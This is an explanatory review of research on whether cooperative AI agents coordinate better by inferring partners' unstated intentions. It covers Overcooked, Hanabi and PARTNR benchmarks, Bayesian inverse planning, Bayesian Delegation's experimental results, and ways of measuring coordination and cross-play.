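# Whether cooperative AI agents that infer unstated intent coordinate better

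## What counts as inferring unstated intent, and what counts as coordinating?

In this field, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a trained neural network, a language model that issues commands, a robot or a person. Intent inference is estimating what another agent is trying to do, when it has not said so, from its actions, its words or the situation. People do this whenever they work together without explaining themselves. Artificial intelligence researchers try to build the same ability into software agents and robots because they expect teams whose members understand one another to waste less effort. This is plausible but not obviously right, since teams can also rely on habit, spoken instructions or watching one another.

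Coordinating means fitting actions together so that agents avoid duplicated work, conflicts and waiting. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) separates three demands of coordination using a task in which two cooks share a kitchen and do not talk. They have to chop a tomato and a lettuce, put both on a plate and carry it out. The cooks should work in parallel when each can do a job alone. They should work on the same job when neither can finish it alone, for instance because only one can reach the tomatoes and only the other can reach the knife. And they have to keep out of each other's way throughout.

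### What a silent partner leaves open

A cook's unstated intent is any goal, sub-task, plan or preference that guides the cook's behaviour and that the cook has not voiced. The final goal might be a salad or a soup, the current sub-task might be chopping the lettuce, and the next action might be a step to the left. Knowing the goal is not enough to predict the next action. Wang and colleagues point out that once the lettuce and tomato are chopped, a cook can combine them and then plate them, or plate either one first. A partner who is certain that the cook is making a salad can therefore still reach for the same plate at the same moment. Inferring the sub-task from an action is also uncertain, because a step towards the counter fits several sub-tasks.

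Unlike a goal, a preference concerns which of several acceptable results or routes an agent likes. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes, although onion soup would earn more. A helper who assumes the player is trying to earn the most but making mistakes, and so drops an onion into the pot, ruins the soup for both.

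Although beliefs differ from intentions, an observer often needs to know someone's beliefs to make sense of their intentions. If one cook moves the lettuce from the fridge to the counter while a second cook's back is turned, the second cook will still go to the fridge to get it. An observer who considers only the second cook's goal, and not their outdated belief about where the lettuce is, would predict a walk to the counter.

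A partner model is whatever an agent represents about its partner. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys models that predict actions, goals and beliefs, among other properties. Theory of mind is more demanding. It is the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a driver who cannot see past the stopped cars ahead but works out from the other drivers' behaviour that a pedestrian must be crossing. This reasoning can be nested, so that an order-0 agent ignores its partner's mind, an order-1 agent models its partner as order-0, and so on.

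Knowing a partner's intention, predicting its action and making good use of the prediction are separate achievements, and an agent can have one without the next. It can also predict an action without knowing the intention. A cook who has noticed that the partner always rinses the knife after chopping can predict the rinse from that habit alone. Even a correct prediction may not lead to a better choice, because a cook may foresee that the partner is about to need the knife and have nothing useful to do about it.

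### Four ways of fitting in

Suppose one cook chops the tomato and the other chops the lettuce. They may have divided the work by convention, a shared way of acting that works because everyone follows it, though another would have worked equally well. An example is "whoever stands nearer the sink takes the lettuce." Following this convention requires no thought about the particular partner, but it fails with a partner from a kitchen with the opposite rule.

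One cook may see the tomato already under the other's knife and pick up the lettuce, which is a reaction to the partner's visible state. The cook infers intent if the partner has only glanced at the tomato and pulled out a chopping board, and the cook concludes that the partner plans to chop it. Inference lets the cook act sooner, at the risk of being wrong. The partner could also say "I'll do the tomato", which removes most of the guesswork but requires a way to communicate, takes effort, and conveys only what the partner thought to mention.

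Teamwork can look equally smooth whether or not anyone inferred anything, so it is poor evidence of inference. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) argue in *Observe, Share, or Predict?* that researchers rarely separate reacting to a partner's observable state from anticipating its behaviour, and therefore too easily credit better coordination to partner modelling. Their own definition of partner modelling covers both, so when an agent is said to "model its partner", we should ask what exactly it represents.

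Coordination also differs from cooperation, the willingness to help. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) use a definition from evolutionary theory, in which a cooperative act costs the actor something and benefits somebody else. Two cooks who are eager to help each other can still keep colliding, while two drivers who care nothing for each other coordinate well enough at a traffic light. Usage varies, however. Wang and colleagues reserve "cooperation" for two agents working on the same sub-task, and in machine learning a "cooperative" problem is one in which all agents receive the same reward.

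### The shared-reward problem

The standard formal version of the cooks' situation is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it with a set of $n$ agents and a set of states, where a state $s$ is a complete description of the kitchen at one moment. At each step, every agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$ from its own set $A_i$. The joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$ with probability $T(s, a, s')$. Each agent then receives its own observation $o_i$, which may reveal only part of the new state, and the team receives one reward, $R(s, a)$.

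An agent acts by a local policy $\pi_i$, a rule that maps the history of its own actions and observations to its next action. The local policies together make up a joint policy $\pi$, and the team's aim is the joint policy with the highest expected total reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\mathcal{H}-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the number of steps and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

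Because the agents share a single reward function $R$, none can gain at another's expense, so willingness to help is built into the problem. (In an assistance game, a related model, the person and the helper also share one reward function, but only the person knows it.) Intent has no symbol of its own. It is part of the partner's policy, which the agent does not see. Wang and colleagues make this explicit by letting their cooks see everything in the kitchen except one another's policies and internal representations.

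Amato notes that the problem becomes much simpler when every agent can see the full state, because one can compute the best joint action for each state and give each agent its part. That works only if all the agents take their parts from the same plan. Suppose the salad kitchen has two knives, and at a single moment each cook must commit to one vegetable. The team earns 1 if the cooks choose differently.

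| | Cook B: tomato | Cook B: lettuce |
|---|---|---|
| **Cook A: tomato** | 0 | 1 |
| **Cook A: lettuce** | 1 | 0 |

Two joint plans are perfect, and nothing in the table favours either. Chopping faster does not help the cooks settle on the same plan. If both use the same rule and independently choose the tomato with probability $p$, they succeed with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than one half. If there is also a third job that needs both cooks, is the only one of its kind and earns 0.8, two strangers should pick it, although it is worse than either perfect plan.

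Training does not remove the difficulty. It can hide it. In self-play, an agent trains or takes its test with copies of itself. Let one training run settle on "A takes the tomato, B the lettuce" and a second run on the reverse; each scores a perfect 1 with its own partner. Cross-play tests an agent with partners from separate training runs or separate builders. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, define the cross-play score of two such two-player policies as the average over both mixed pairings,

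$$\text{cross-play score} = \frac{J(\alpha_1, \beta_2) + J(\alpha_2, \beta_1)}{2},$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the local policy that training run $k$ produced for cook A, and $\beta_k$ the one it produced for cook B. In the salad kitchen one mixed pair goes for the tomato twice, the other goes for the lettuce twice, and the score is 0.

Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work well with an unfamiliar partner from the first encounter, with no joint training. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), which introduced the term, traces one source of failure to symmetries like the one in the table, which agents have no good way to break. Watching the partner can break them, but only if one agent's choice is visible before the other's is final. If cook B reaches for the tomato a second before A has to commit, A can infer B's choice and take the lettuce. If both reach for the same ingredient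 at once, and both switch after seeing the other's hand, they still conflict.

Mistakes about a partner also do more harm in shared-reward problems than in contests. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the human errs. In the collaborative tree, the agent expects the human to aim for the best joint outcome, 8 points, but the human goes the other way and both get 1.

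### Three places to test it

Most of the experiments on trained agents use a version of Overcooked, a video game about cooks in a cramped kitchen. In Carroll and colleagues' version, two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it for 20 points. Some layouts make the players bump into each other, and others force them to divide the work. Wang and colleagues built a separate version with chopping and salads. In one layout of the later OvercookedV2, only one player sees the recipe, so the other must infer it from the ingredients its partner carries.

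Hanabi is a card game in which two to five players jointly build five coloured stacks, each running from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. Players see everyone's cards except their own. A hint points out all of one player's cards of a chosen colour or rank, and uses one of a small stock of tokens. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify every card it needs to play, so players infer more from a hint than it states. If a teammate uses a token to point out a single red card, the player holding it is told its colour and can infer that it is probably playable, because the teammate probably had a reason for the hint.

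*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) presents 100,000 generated household tasks, described in ordinary language and set in 60 simulated houses. Some leave the agents free to split the work, some constrain where objects go or in what order, and some include steps, such as washing dishes, that the human partner can do but the robot cannot. The instruction states the goal, so the main thing left unstated is who is doing which part. Interpreting hints in Hanabi is therefore a different skill from making sure a plate isn't fetched twice in PARTNR.

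### From joint intentions to ad hoc teams

Early theorists of artificial teamwork dealt with unstated intent largely by requiring agents to state it. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast ordinary traffic, which is coordinated but involves no teamwork, with a convoy. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, had already examined the convoy in detail. Driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home; both intend this, and each knows that the other does. Then B pulls over with engine trouble. A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on. The convoy then fails because A read an intention into an ambiguous action, even though neither driver was selfish. B may also foresee this misreading and be afraid to stop.

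Their remedy is joint commitment. Each member keeps the goal until the team mutually believes that it is achieved, impossible or no longer wanted. A member who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible takes on the goal of letting the others know. Without a signal from B, A must keep assuming that B is following. The theory assumes that agents can always reach mutual belief eventually, but two silent cooks cannot count on doing so.

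*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) uses the example of a meal in which Kate makes an appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert together. Under its theory, SharedPlans, a group has a collaborative plan when its members mutually believe in at least a partial recipe, intend that the whole succeed and that their partners succeed at their parts, and have individual or joint plans for the parts. Kate doesn't need to know how Dan makes lasagna, but she must consider whether they will want the same pan, and tell him if so. Tambe (1996) built one such formal theory into a working multi-agent system when few others had. Philosophers have since questioned whether acting together requires special shared mental states. *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly* (Butterfill and Sinigaglia, 2022) proposes starting from the notion of a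 collective goal, which leaves the mechanism open.

Research on plan recognition developed alongside this work and focused on the observer. Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978), in *The plan recognition problem*, described a system called BELIEVER, a psychological theory of how people infer an actor's goal and organize the actions they see into a plan. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, treats recognition as the inverse of planning. The same idea underlies later work on inverse planning, where the observer looks for a goal that would make the observed actions sensible. In Kautz's example, somebody fetches a gun, which fits both hunting and robbing a bank. If the person then goes to a bank, robbery would explain both actions, but the person could also be cashing a cheque on the way to hunt. Kautz's recognizer prefers the single plan that explains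 everything, and it needs a complete list of possible plans. He also distinguishes "keyhole" recognition, in which the actor takes no account of the observer, from "intended" recognition, in which the actor behaves so as to make the plan clear, for example by holding up a tomato a moment longer than necessary so that a kitchen partner notices it.

In ad hoc teamwork, an agent has work of its own to do, unlike Kautz's observer, and has made no prior agreement with its teammates, unlike the members of a convoy. According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Bowling and McCracken introduced the problem in 2005, and Stone and his co-authors formally defined it in 2010. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, by Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, gives the example of strangers without a common language who rush to help an injured cyclist. They share a goal but don't know which of them has a phone or knows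 first aid. The paper's challenge was to build a single agent that could join such a group and be useful. To compare two candidates, it proposed drawing a team that can already do the task, removing one member at random, and putting each candidate in the empty place in turn. The better candidate is the one whose team scores higher over many draws. The other members stay the same throughout because nobody can reprogram them in an ad hoc team.

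## How can an agent work out a partner's intention from its actions?

An agent that joins an ad hoc team has little evidence of its teammates' intentions except their actions. It can estimate those intentions through inverse planning, which means searching for a goal that would make the actions sensible. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) traces the current version of this method to work from 2007 and 2009, in which Chris Baker and his colleagues combined inverse planning with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

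### One step towards the tomato

Suppose a partner stands in a corridor with a tomato four steps to the left and a lettuce four steps to the right. The observer starts with a list of possible intentions and a prior for each, which is its probability before the partner acts. Here the possible intentions are "fetch the tomato" and "fetch the lettuce", each with a prior of 0.5.

The observer then works out how good each action would be under each intention. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) defines the action value $Q_g(s,a)$ as the negative of the cost of reaching goal $g$ from state $s$ when starting with action $a$, and computes it with a standard search for the lowest-cost plan. If the partner wants the tomato, stepping left begins a four-step route to it, so the value is −4. Stepping right leaves the tomato five steps away, which makes six steps in total, so the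 value is −6. If the partner wants the lettuce, the two values swap.

A flawless partner would always take the action with the higher value. Real partners sometimes don't, so the observer turns the values into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}.$$

With $\beta$ set to 1, a partner who wants the tomato steps left with probability $e^{-4}/(e^{-4}+e^{-6})$, or 0.88, and one who wants the lettuce does so with probability 0.12.

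Now the partner steps left. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the observed action and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior:

$$P(\text{tomato} \mid \text{left}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.12} = 0.88.$$

A second step to the left raises it to 0.98. By then the action values have changed, because the partner is three steps from the tomato and five from the lettuce, but the better action is still worth 2 more than the worse one, and the softmax depends only on that difference. The observer can now plan a response, which in this kitchen means going for the lettuce.

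An observer learns nothing about its partner's goal from an action that fits both goals equally well. Suppose both dishes need a plate, and the partner would fetch it first with probability 0.9 whichever vegetable it planned to use. When the observer sees it fetch the plate, it multiplies the weight on each goal by 0.9, so the posterior stays at 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 after ten such actions.

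A partner that moves at random causes a worse problem, because the observer becomes confident about an intention that doesn't exist. After a single random step, it is 88% sure that the partner wants a particular vegetable. Opposite steps cancel out, but after ten random steps in a longer corridor, the observer is at least 98% sure of one vegetable about three times in four. This happens because Bayes' rule divides probability only among the intentions on the observer's list, and wandering isn't on it. If the observer adds wandering as a third intention, with equal priors for all three and a 0.5 probability that a wandering partner steps in either direction, two steps to the left give 0.75 for the tomato, 0.24 for wandering and 0.01 for the lettuce. That is a much more reasonable estimate after only two steps.

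### How much rationality to assume

$\beta$ is the rationality parameter, or inverse temperature. When $\beta$ is 0, the partner chooses actions at random, and when it is large, the partner almost always chooses the best one. In the corridor, after one step to the left, the posterior probability that the tomato is the goal is 0.73 if $\beta$ is 0.5 and 0.998 if $\beta$ is 3. The value of $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the action values. Counting half-steps instead of steps would double every action value, and halving $\beta$ would cancel the change.

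Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when an observer assumes the wrong $\beta$ in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Their observer infers a person's reward function (what the person values) from demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They prove that the observer becomes more confident as its assumed $\beta$ rises, however well the person actually chooses. If the person then makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially with the assumed $\beta$, so the observer ends up confident and wrong. Assuming too low a $\beta$ is safer. When the person chooses optimally, the true reward function remains among the best explanations at any $\beta$.

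Ghosal and colleagues' simulations in small grid worlds support this. When the simulated people made many mistakes, an observer that used the default $\beta$ of 1 did much worse than one that had first fitted $\beta$ to their behaviour, and the fitted value worked about as well as the true one. Fitting took only five responses to each of four known reward functions. Where no such data exist, they advise guessing a low $\beta$. That advice is less obviously right in a kitchen, where an observer that assumes a low $\beta$ needs more steps to infer its partner's intention and the partner may be waiting for it.

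A single $\beta$ also treats all mistakes as random slips. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that researchers usually fix one value to cover all the noise in people's choices, and proposes varying $\beta$ across observations so that choices likely to reflect a bias count for less. *Human irrationality* (2021) shows why the kind of mistake matters. A short-sighted walker heads for a nearby reward because a second reward lies beyond the few steps they consider. An observer who assumes softmax behaviour concludes that the second reward can't be much better. In the paper's experiments, irrationality damaged inference far more when the observer assumed the wrong kind than when the observer knew about it.

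Ghosal and colleagues, however, found that a softmax model with a fitted $\beta$ helped even with people whose errors were systematic. The two findings may not conflict. The mistaken observer in *Human irrationality* used a fixed $\beta$ of 10, so some of the damage could have come from assuming too much rationality rather than the wrong kind. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models the planning directly. Its observer assumes that the partner has limited planning ability and replans along the way, so it can infer the goal even from actions that fail or double back.

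### Bayesian Delegation

Wang and colleagues' method, Bayesian Delegation, builds inverse planning into cooks who have to act while they infer. All the cooks know the recipe and the list of sub-tasks, so they only need to infer who is doing which. With two cooks, $i$ and $j$, and two available sub-tasks, there are four possible allocations: $i$ takes the first and $j$ the second, the reverse, both take the first, or both take the second. In general, $k$ sub-tasks and $n$ cooks give $k^n$ allocations.

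The prior comes from the state of the kitchen. An allocation gets probability zero if it includes a sub-task that nobody can start yet, such as plating a tomato that is still whole. The others get

$$P(ta) \propto \sum_{\mathcal{T} \in ta} \frac{1}{V_{\mathcal{T}}(s)},$$

where $ta$ is the allocation and $V_{\mathcal{T}}(s)$ is the estimated cost of finishing sub-task $\mathcal{T}$ from the current state. A job that costs 5 adds 1/5 to the weight and a job that costs 10 adds 1/10, so each cook starts out expecting the team to do the quick jobs first. The cooks recompute the prior whenever a sub-task becomes available or somebody completes one.

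Between those moments they update on what they see:

$$P(ta \mid H) \propto P(ta) \prod_{t} \prod_{i} P(a_{i,t} \mid s_t, \mathcal{T}_i),$$

where $H$ is the history of states and actions, $\mathcal{T}_i$ is the sub-task that the allocation gives to cook $i$, and the probability of each action comes from the softmax with $\beta = 1.3$. A cook includes its own actions in this product and ignores its private knowledge of what it was trying to do. This looks odd, but it means that all the cooks reason from the same public evidence, which should help them settle on the same allocation.

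At every time step, each cook picks the most probable allocation of sub-tasks and plans its own part. If its partner seems to be on a different sub-task, the cook assumes the partner will move as if everyone else stood still, and finds its own best route around those movements. This makes the cook an order-1 agent that models an order-0 partner. If the partner seems to be on the same sub-task, the cook works out the best joint plan, as if a central planner controlled them both, and carries out its own half. Cooks that plan this way pass food to each other across a counter without being programmed to.

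A cook that acts only on the most probable allocation behaves the same way whether that allocation's probability is 0.51 or 0.99. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) shows the danger of this at a simulated road junction. A robot car that planned using only the other driver's most probable intention made overconfident moves, and in some cases both cars entered the junction and had to brake. Planning with the whole posterior was safer in two of the scenarios. Wang and colleagues' cooks are partly protected because they reconsider at every step and a wrong step in a kitchen does little harm.

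### How much the updating contributed

Wang and colleagues tested Bayesian Delegation in an open kitchen, a kitchen with a narrow gap between its halves, and a kitchen with a full barrier that keeps each cook on its own side. They paired each kitchen with three recipes to make nine tasks, and each agent attempted each task with 20 random seeds and a limit of 100 time steps. They compared the method with four simpler agents. The uniform-priors agent updates its beliefs but starts with all allocations equally probable. The fixed-beliefs agent starts with the same prior as Bayesian Delegation but never updates it. The divide-and-conquer agent updates its beliefs but rules out any allocation in which two cooks share a sub-task. The greedy agent takes whichever sub-task it can finish soonest and ignores the other cooks.

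| Agent | Steps, two copies | Sub-tasks completed, two copies | Steps, three copies | Steps, paired with other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 98% | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Fixed beliefs | 37.6 | 95% | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Uniform priors | 50.4 | 94% | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| Divide and conquer | 71.6 | 61% | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 57% | 75.9 | 63.4 |

Bayesian Delegation takes half as long as the greedy agent, but very little of that gain comes from watching the partner. With two cooks, the fixed-beliefs agents, which learn nothing from each other's actions, need 37.6 steps on average, so updating beliefs saves 2.3 steps, or about 6%. The standard errors of the two averages are 1.4 and 1.6, so if the runs were independent, the saving is hard to tell from zero.

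The prior has a much larger effect, since the average rises to 50.4 without it. Each cook computes this prior from the kitchen, and two cooks who run the same program compute roughly the same one, so they largely agree on who should do what before either moves. This is closer to following a convention than to inferring a partner's intention, and it works only for partners who would assess the kitchen in the same way.

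Updating matters more with three cooks, where it saves 6.8 steps, or about 16%. That difference is more than two standard errors. Three plans can clash in more ways, and a bad guess about one teammate can spoil the other's work. Wang and colleagues also counted "shuffles", actions that undo the previous action, such as stepping left and then right. In teams of two, cooks with fixed beliefs averaged 2.6 shuffles, against 1.0 for Bayesian Delegation, but in teams of three both averaged about 1.6. The time saved in the larger team therefore probably came from dividing the work better, not from shuffling less.

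The difference between agents also depends on the task. All five do about equally well at chopping a single tomato in an open kitchen. Making the salad with a full barrier between the cooks is the opposite extreme, because neither cook can do everything alone and they must settle on one of three possible assembly orders. Fixed-beliefs and greedy cooks manage this only by luck. Often one holds the plate and the other the lettuce, each waiting for the other to put something down. Cooks with Bayesian Delegation get out of this because one yields, as long as the team still makes progress.

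Divide and conquer watches its partner and updates its beliefs, but in teams of two it does no better than the greedy agent. This is largely because it can't represent a shared job, so it fails where the cooks must pass food across the barrier. Inference was of little use there because the agent couldn't plan around what it had inferred.

### Unfamiliar partners and human judges

All of those teams consisted of copies of the same agent. Wang and colleagues also paired each agent with the other four types, none of which it had met before. Bayesian Delegation had the best average, 48.3 steps, but the uniform-priors agent took only 0.6 steps more, a difference of less than one standard error. No agent was paired with its own type, so these averages cover slightly different sets of partners, and it is fairer to compare two agents only on the partners they share. With the uniform-priors, divide-and-conquer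 and greedy agents as partners, Bayesian Delegation averaged 51.5 steps and the fixed-beliefs agent 53.9. Most of this difference came from the greedy partner (58.9 against 63.3), which a cook has the most to gain from watching because it takes no account of anybody else.

The prior again explains a lot. Two uniform-priors cooks need about 50 steps, but a uniform-priors cook needs 38.0 with a fixed-beliefs partner and 36.6 with a Bayesian Delegation partner. It seems to be enough for one cook in the pair to start with sensible expectations. All of these cooks choose from the same list of sub-tasks, though, so they have much more in common than two cooks from different builders would.

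To see whether the inferences resemble human ones, Wang and colleagues recruited 60 people online and kept the 45 whose practice answers showed they understood the instructions. Each person watched six short scenes of two cooks and used a slider to make 51 judgments of how likely the cooks were to be doing particular jobs. The average judgments correlated better with Bayesian Delegation's inferences than with those of any of the four simpler models. In one scene, a cook moves to put a chopped tomato on a counter, which could mean that it is about to be plated or that the cook is clearing the way to chop lettuce. The participants' judgments and the model's inferences were both uncertain at first, and both settled on plating a few steps later. Wang and colleagues chose $\beta$ to fit these same judgments, so the results slightly overstate the match, although adjusting a single number leaves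 little room for overfitting. Because the participants only watched, the experiment did not test how well the method works with a human partner.

### The bill, and the list of sub-tasks

Inverse planning takes a lot of computation because the observer has to solve a planning problem for every intention it considers. In Wang and colleagues' simulations of kitchens with a handful of objects, each two-agent run took roughly three hours on one processor core and up to 15 gigabytes of memory. The number of possible task allocations also multiplies with every added cook. An agent can avoid most of this computation by learning a partner model from recorded behaviour, if recordings are available.

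The method also needs a complete list of sub-tasks. Wang and colleagues generate theirs by writing the recipe in a formal planning language and searching for all the shortest ways to complete it. If a partner does something outside the list, such as washing a pan, the observer will attribute it to whichever listed sub-task fits best. The list is also too coarse in places. A cook who has passed the lettuce across the barrier has finished its part of a joint sub-task, but it can't recognize this, so it doesn't move on.

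Several successors use a language model to generate the list of hypotheses. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses one to propose what an agent might prefer and estimate how likely each action would be under each hypothesis, then applies Bayes' rule. *AutoToM* (2025) similarly proposes a small set of hypotheses for each hidden mental state and discards the implausible ones before the Bayesian calculation.

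*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes ROTE, a system that predicts behaviour without inferring goals. ROTE uses a language model to write short computer programs that would reproduce the observed behaviour, such as "patrol the room clockwise", and weights the programs by Bayes' rule. Writing the programs is slow, but running them is fast, so predicting many steps ahead takes far less computation than it does with methods that reason afresh each time. ROTE beat the alternatives, including AutoToM, by up to 50% in accuracy, and predicted people's next moves in a grid world about as well as other people did. People were clearly better on some tasks, including one with a definite goal, moving all the pink blocks into a corner. Jha and colleagues tested only prediction, not whether an agent equipped with ROTE would be a better teammate.

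Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, studied what an agent does with its estimate. Their agent tracks which skill the partner is using, such as chopping or plating, by comparing the partner's moves with those it would make itself. A language model chooses the agent's own skill, and the agent interrupts that skill only if the partner does something that contradicts a confident estimate. In an open kitchen, ProAgent, a language-model planner without this mechanism, identified the partner's skill about as often as the new agent did (78% of the time, against 79%). But even when its estimate was correct, ProAgent chose or continued an unsuitable skill at 41% of decision points, against 20% for the new agent. The improvement shrank to 5 percentage points in a layout where the two must depend on each other, and agents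 trained by reinforcement learning still scored higher in most settings. The list of skills is still fixed and written by hand.

Actions that fit many goals remain hard for all these methods to interpret. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem with 30 recipes that share many steps, where a robot must infer which one a simulated person is making. The recipes take 18.7 steps on average. The pair needed 11.0 extra steps when the robot used an adapted version of Bayesian Delegation, but only 0.7 when it steered towards situations where the person's actions would reveal their goal. For example, if the person might be making either oatmeal or a parfait, the robot fetches a spoon, which suits both, and leaves the person to reach for the salt or the sugar, which shows which recipe they are making.

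Part of that gap comes from the adaptation. Wang and colleagues' cooks know the recipe, act simultaneously and can share a job. Here the recipe had to be inferred, the partners took turns and they could not share a job. The adapted version also looked two moves ahead, while the steering robot looked four. The problem with the plate in the corridor example still applies, because a robot that only watches has to wait for an informative action and may fetch the wrong things in the meantime.

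Other successors change what the observer infers or what it counts as evidence. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) estimates what a partner is physically able to do and plans around those limits on new tasks. Groholski, Gu and Gopalan (2026), in *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, extend Bayesian Delegation to kitchens where new orders keep arriving and cooks can't always see each other's work. When a cook is too uncertain about the task allocation, it announces who it thinks is doing what. The listener treats the announcement as another observation in Bayes' rule, using a language model to estimate how probable it is under each allocation. Talking made little difference when the cooks could see everything. With limited visibility, cooks that talked finished an average of 18 steps sooner than silent ones using the same method, but there were only six runs per condition, and messages carried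 no penalty and always arrived.

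## How can a gain in coordination be measured and traced to inference?

If a team finishes sooner after one of its agents gains an inference step, the cause may instead be a longer prompt, more computation or a partner that happens to think the way the agent does. Researchers therefore need to measure how well the team coordinates and test separately whether inference made the difference.

### Scores, steps and collisions

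The most common measure is the task score, such as the points a team earns for soups. It mixes coordination with individual skill, so a cook who learns to chop faster raises it without attending to the partner. The score also depends on how good the partner is, which *ZSC-Eval* (2023) points out is ignored by a plain average over partners. *ZSC-Eval* instead compares an agent's score with that of an agent trained to approximate the ideal teammate for the same partner. By that standard, scoring 40 points with a partner when the most the team could earn is 50 is better than scoring 60 with a partner when the most is 100.

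Completion time reveals wasted effort that a success rate misses, because two teams can both finish a salad while one takes twice as long. It should be reported with a success rate, though, because an episode in PARTNR ends when both agents declare themselves done, so a team can also save time by giving up early. Completion time also doesn't show how the two agents divided the work, since it is measured until the slower one finishes. Szlatincsán and colleagues therefore also record, for each agent, the share of its planning steps that come after its partner has stopped. A high share means that one agent is often left to work alone.

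Other measures count coordination failures directly. For duplicated work, Szlatincsán and colleagues divide the number of unnecessary rearrangements of objects by the total number of actions, and Goel and colleagues record how often both agents pursue the same skill at once. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) measures collisions as blocked attempts to move per delivery. Idle time can be counted as steps spent waiting. These measures reflect coordination more closely than a score does, but they can improve while the team gets worse. For example, a cook who stands in the corner never collides with anybody or duplicates work. Dividing collisions by deliveries helps a little, since the team also makes fewer deliveries when one cook does nothing.

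None of these numbers distinguishes inference from a shared convention, which can make teamwork look just as smooth.

### Changing the partner

Cross-play shows how much of a score depends on conventions that only the training partners share. Suppose three training runs each produce a cook A and a cook B, and researchers test every combination. These invented scores are out of 100:

| | Cook B from run 1 | Cook B from run 2 | Cook B from run 3 |
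|---|---|---|---|
| **Cook A from run 1** | 96 | 90 | 12 |
| **Cook A from run 2** | 88 | 94 | 16 |
| **Cook A from run 3** | 10 | 18 | 98 |

The self-play average is the mean of the diagonal, 96. The cross-play average is the mean of the other six cells, 39. The gap of 57 points shows that the cooks rely heavily on habits they formed with their own partners. But no pairing scores close to 39, because runs 1 and 2 learned compatible habits, while run 3, which has the best self-play score, learned habits incompatible with theirs. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* deals with this by also reporting the cross-play average without the worst model, which would be 89 here, though printing the whole table is better.

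A small gap doesn't necessarily show good coordination, because agents that do equally badly with every partner also have one. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) therefore discards any version of an agent that does badly in self-play before comparing the rest. Its main criticism is that separate training runs usually differ only in their random seed, so it also pairs agents whose builders made different implementation choices. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) raises a similar concern, that agents with the same architecture may keep some implicit knowledge of one another, and tests its agents with 40 partners from four training methods that weren't designed to produce good teammates for strangers.

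Even a perfect cross-play score wouldn't show that the agents infer anything, because every training run might have produced the same convention. Other-Play improves cross-play by discouraging arbitrary conventions during training, which doesn't require an agent to infer its partner's intentions.

### Checking the prediction itself

A more direct approach is to ask the agent what its partner will do and check the answer. The agent's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the score from guessing. *ToM2Vec* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents six possible answers to each question about a partner, so random guessing would be right 17% of the time. In a kitchen where the partner spends most of its time walking, an agent could also do well by always answering "walking", so the fair comparison there is with always choosing the most common action rather than with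 random guessing.

When a partner is already on its way to the fridge, an agent that answers "going to the fridge" has recognised the current action without anticipating the next one. Szlatincsán and colleagues therefore score each prediction twice, once accepting the current action as correct and once accepting only the next.

Studies also need to measure behaviour alongside prediction accuracy. In the open kitchen, ProAgent pursued the same skill as its partner 30% of the time, compared with 15% for Goel and colleagues' agent, although that agent predicted the partner's skill no better than ProAgent did.

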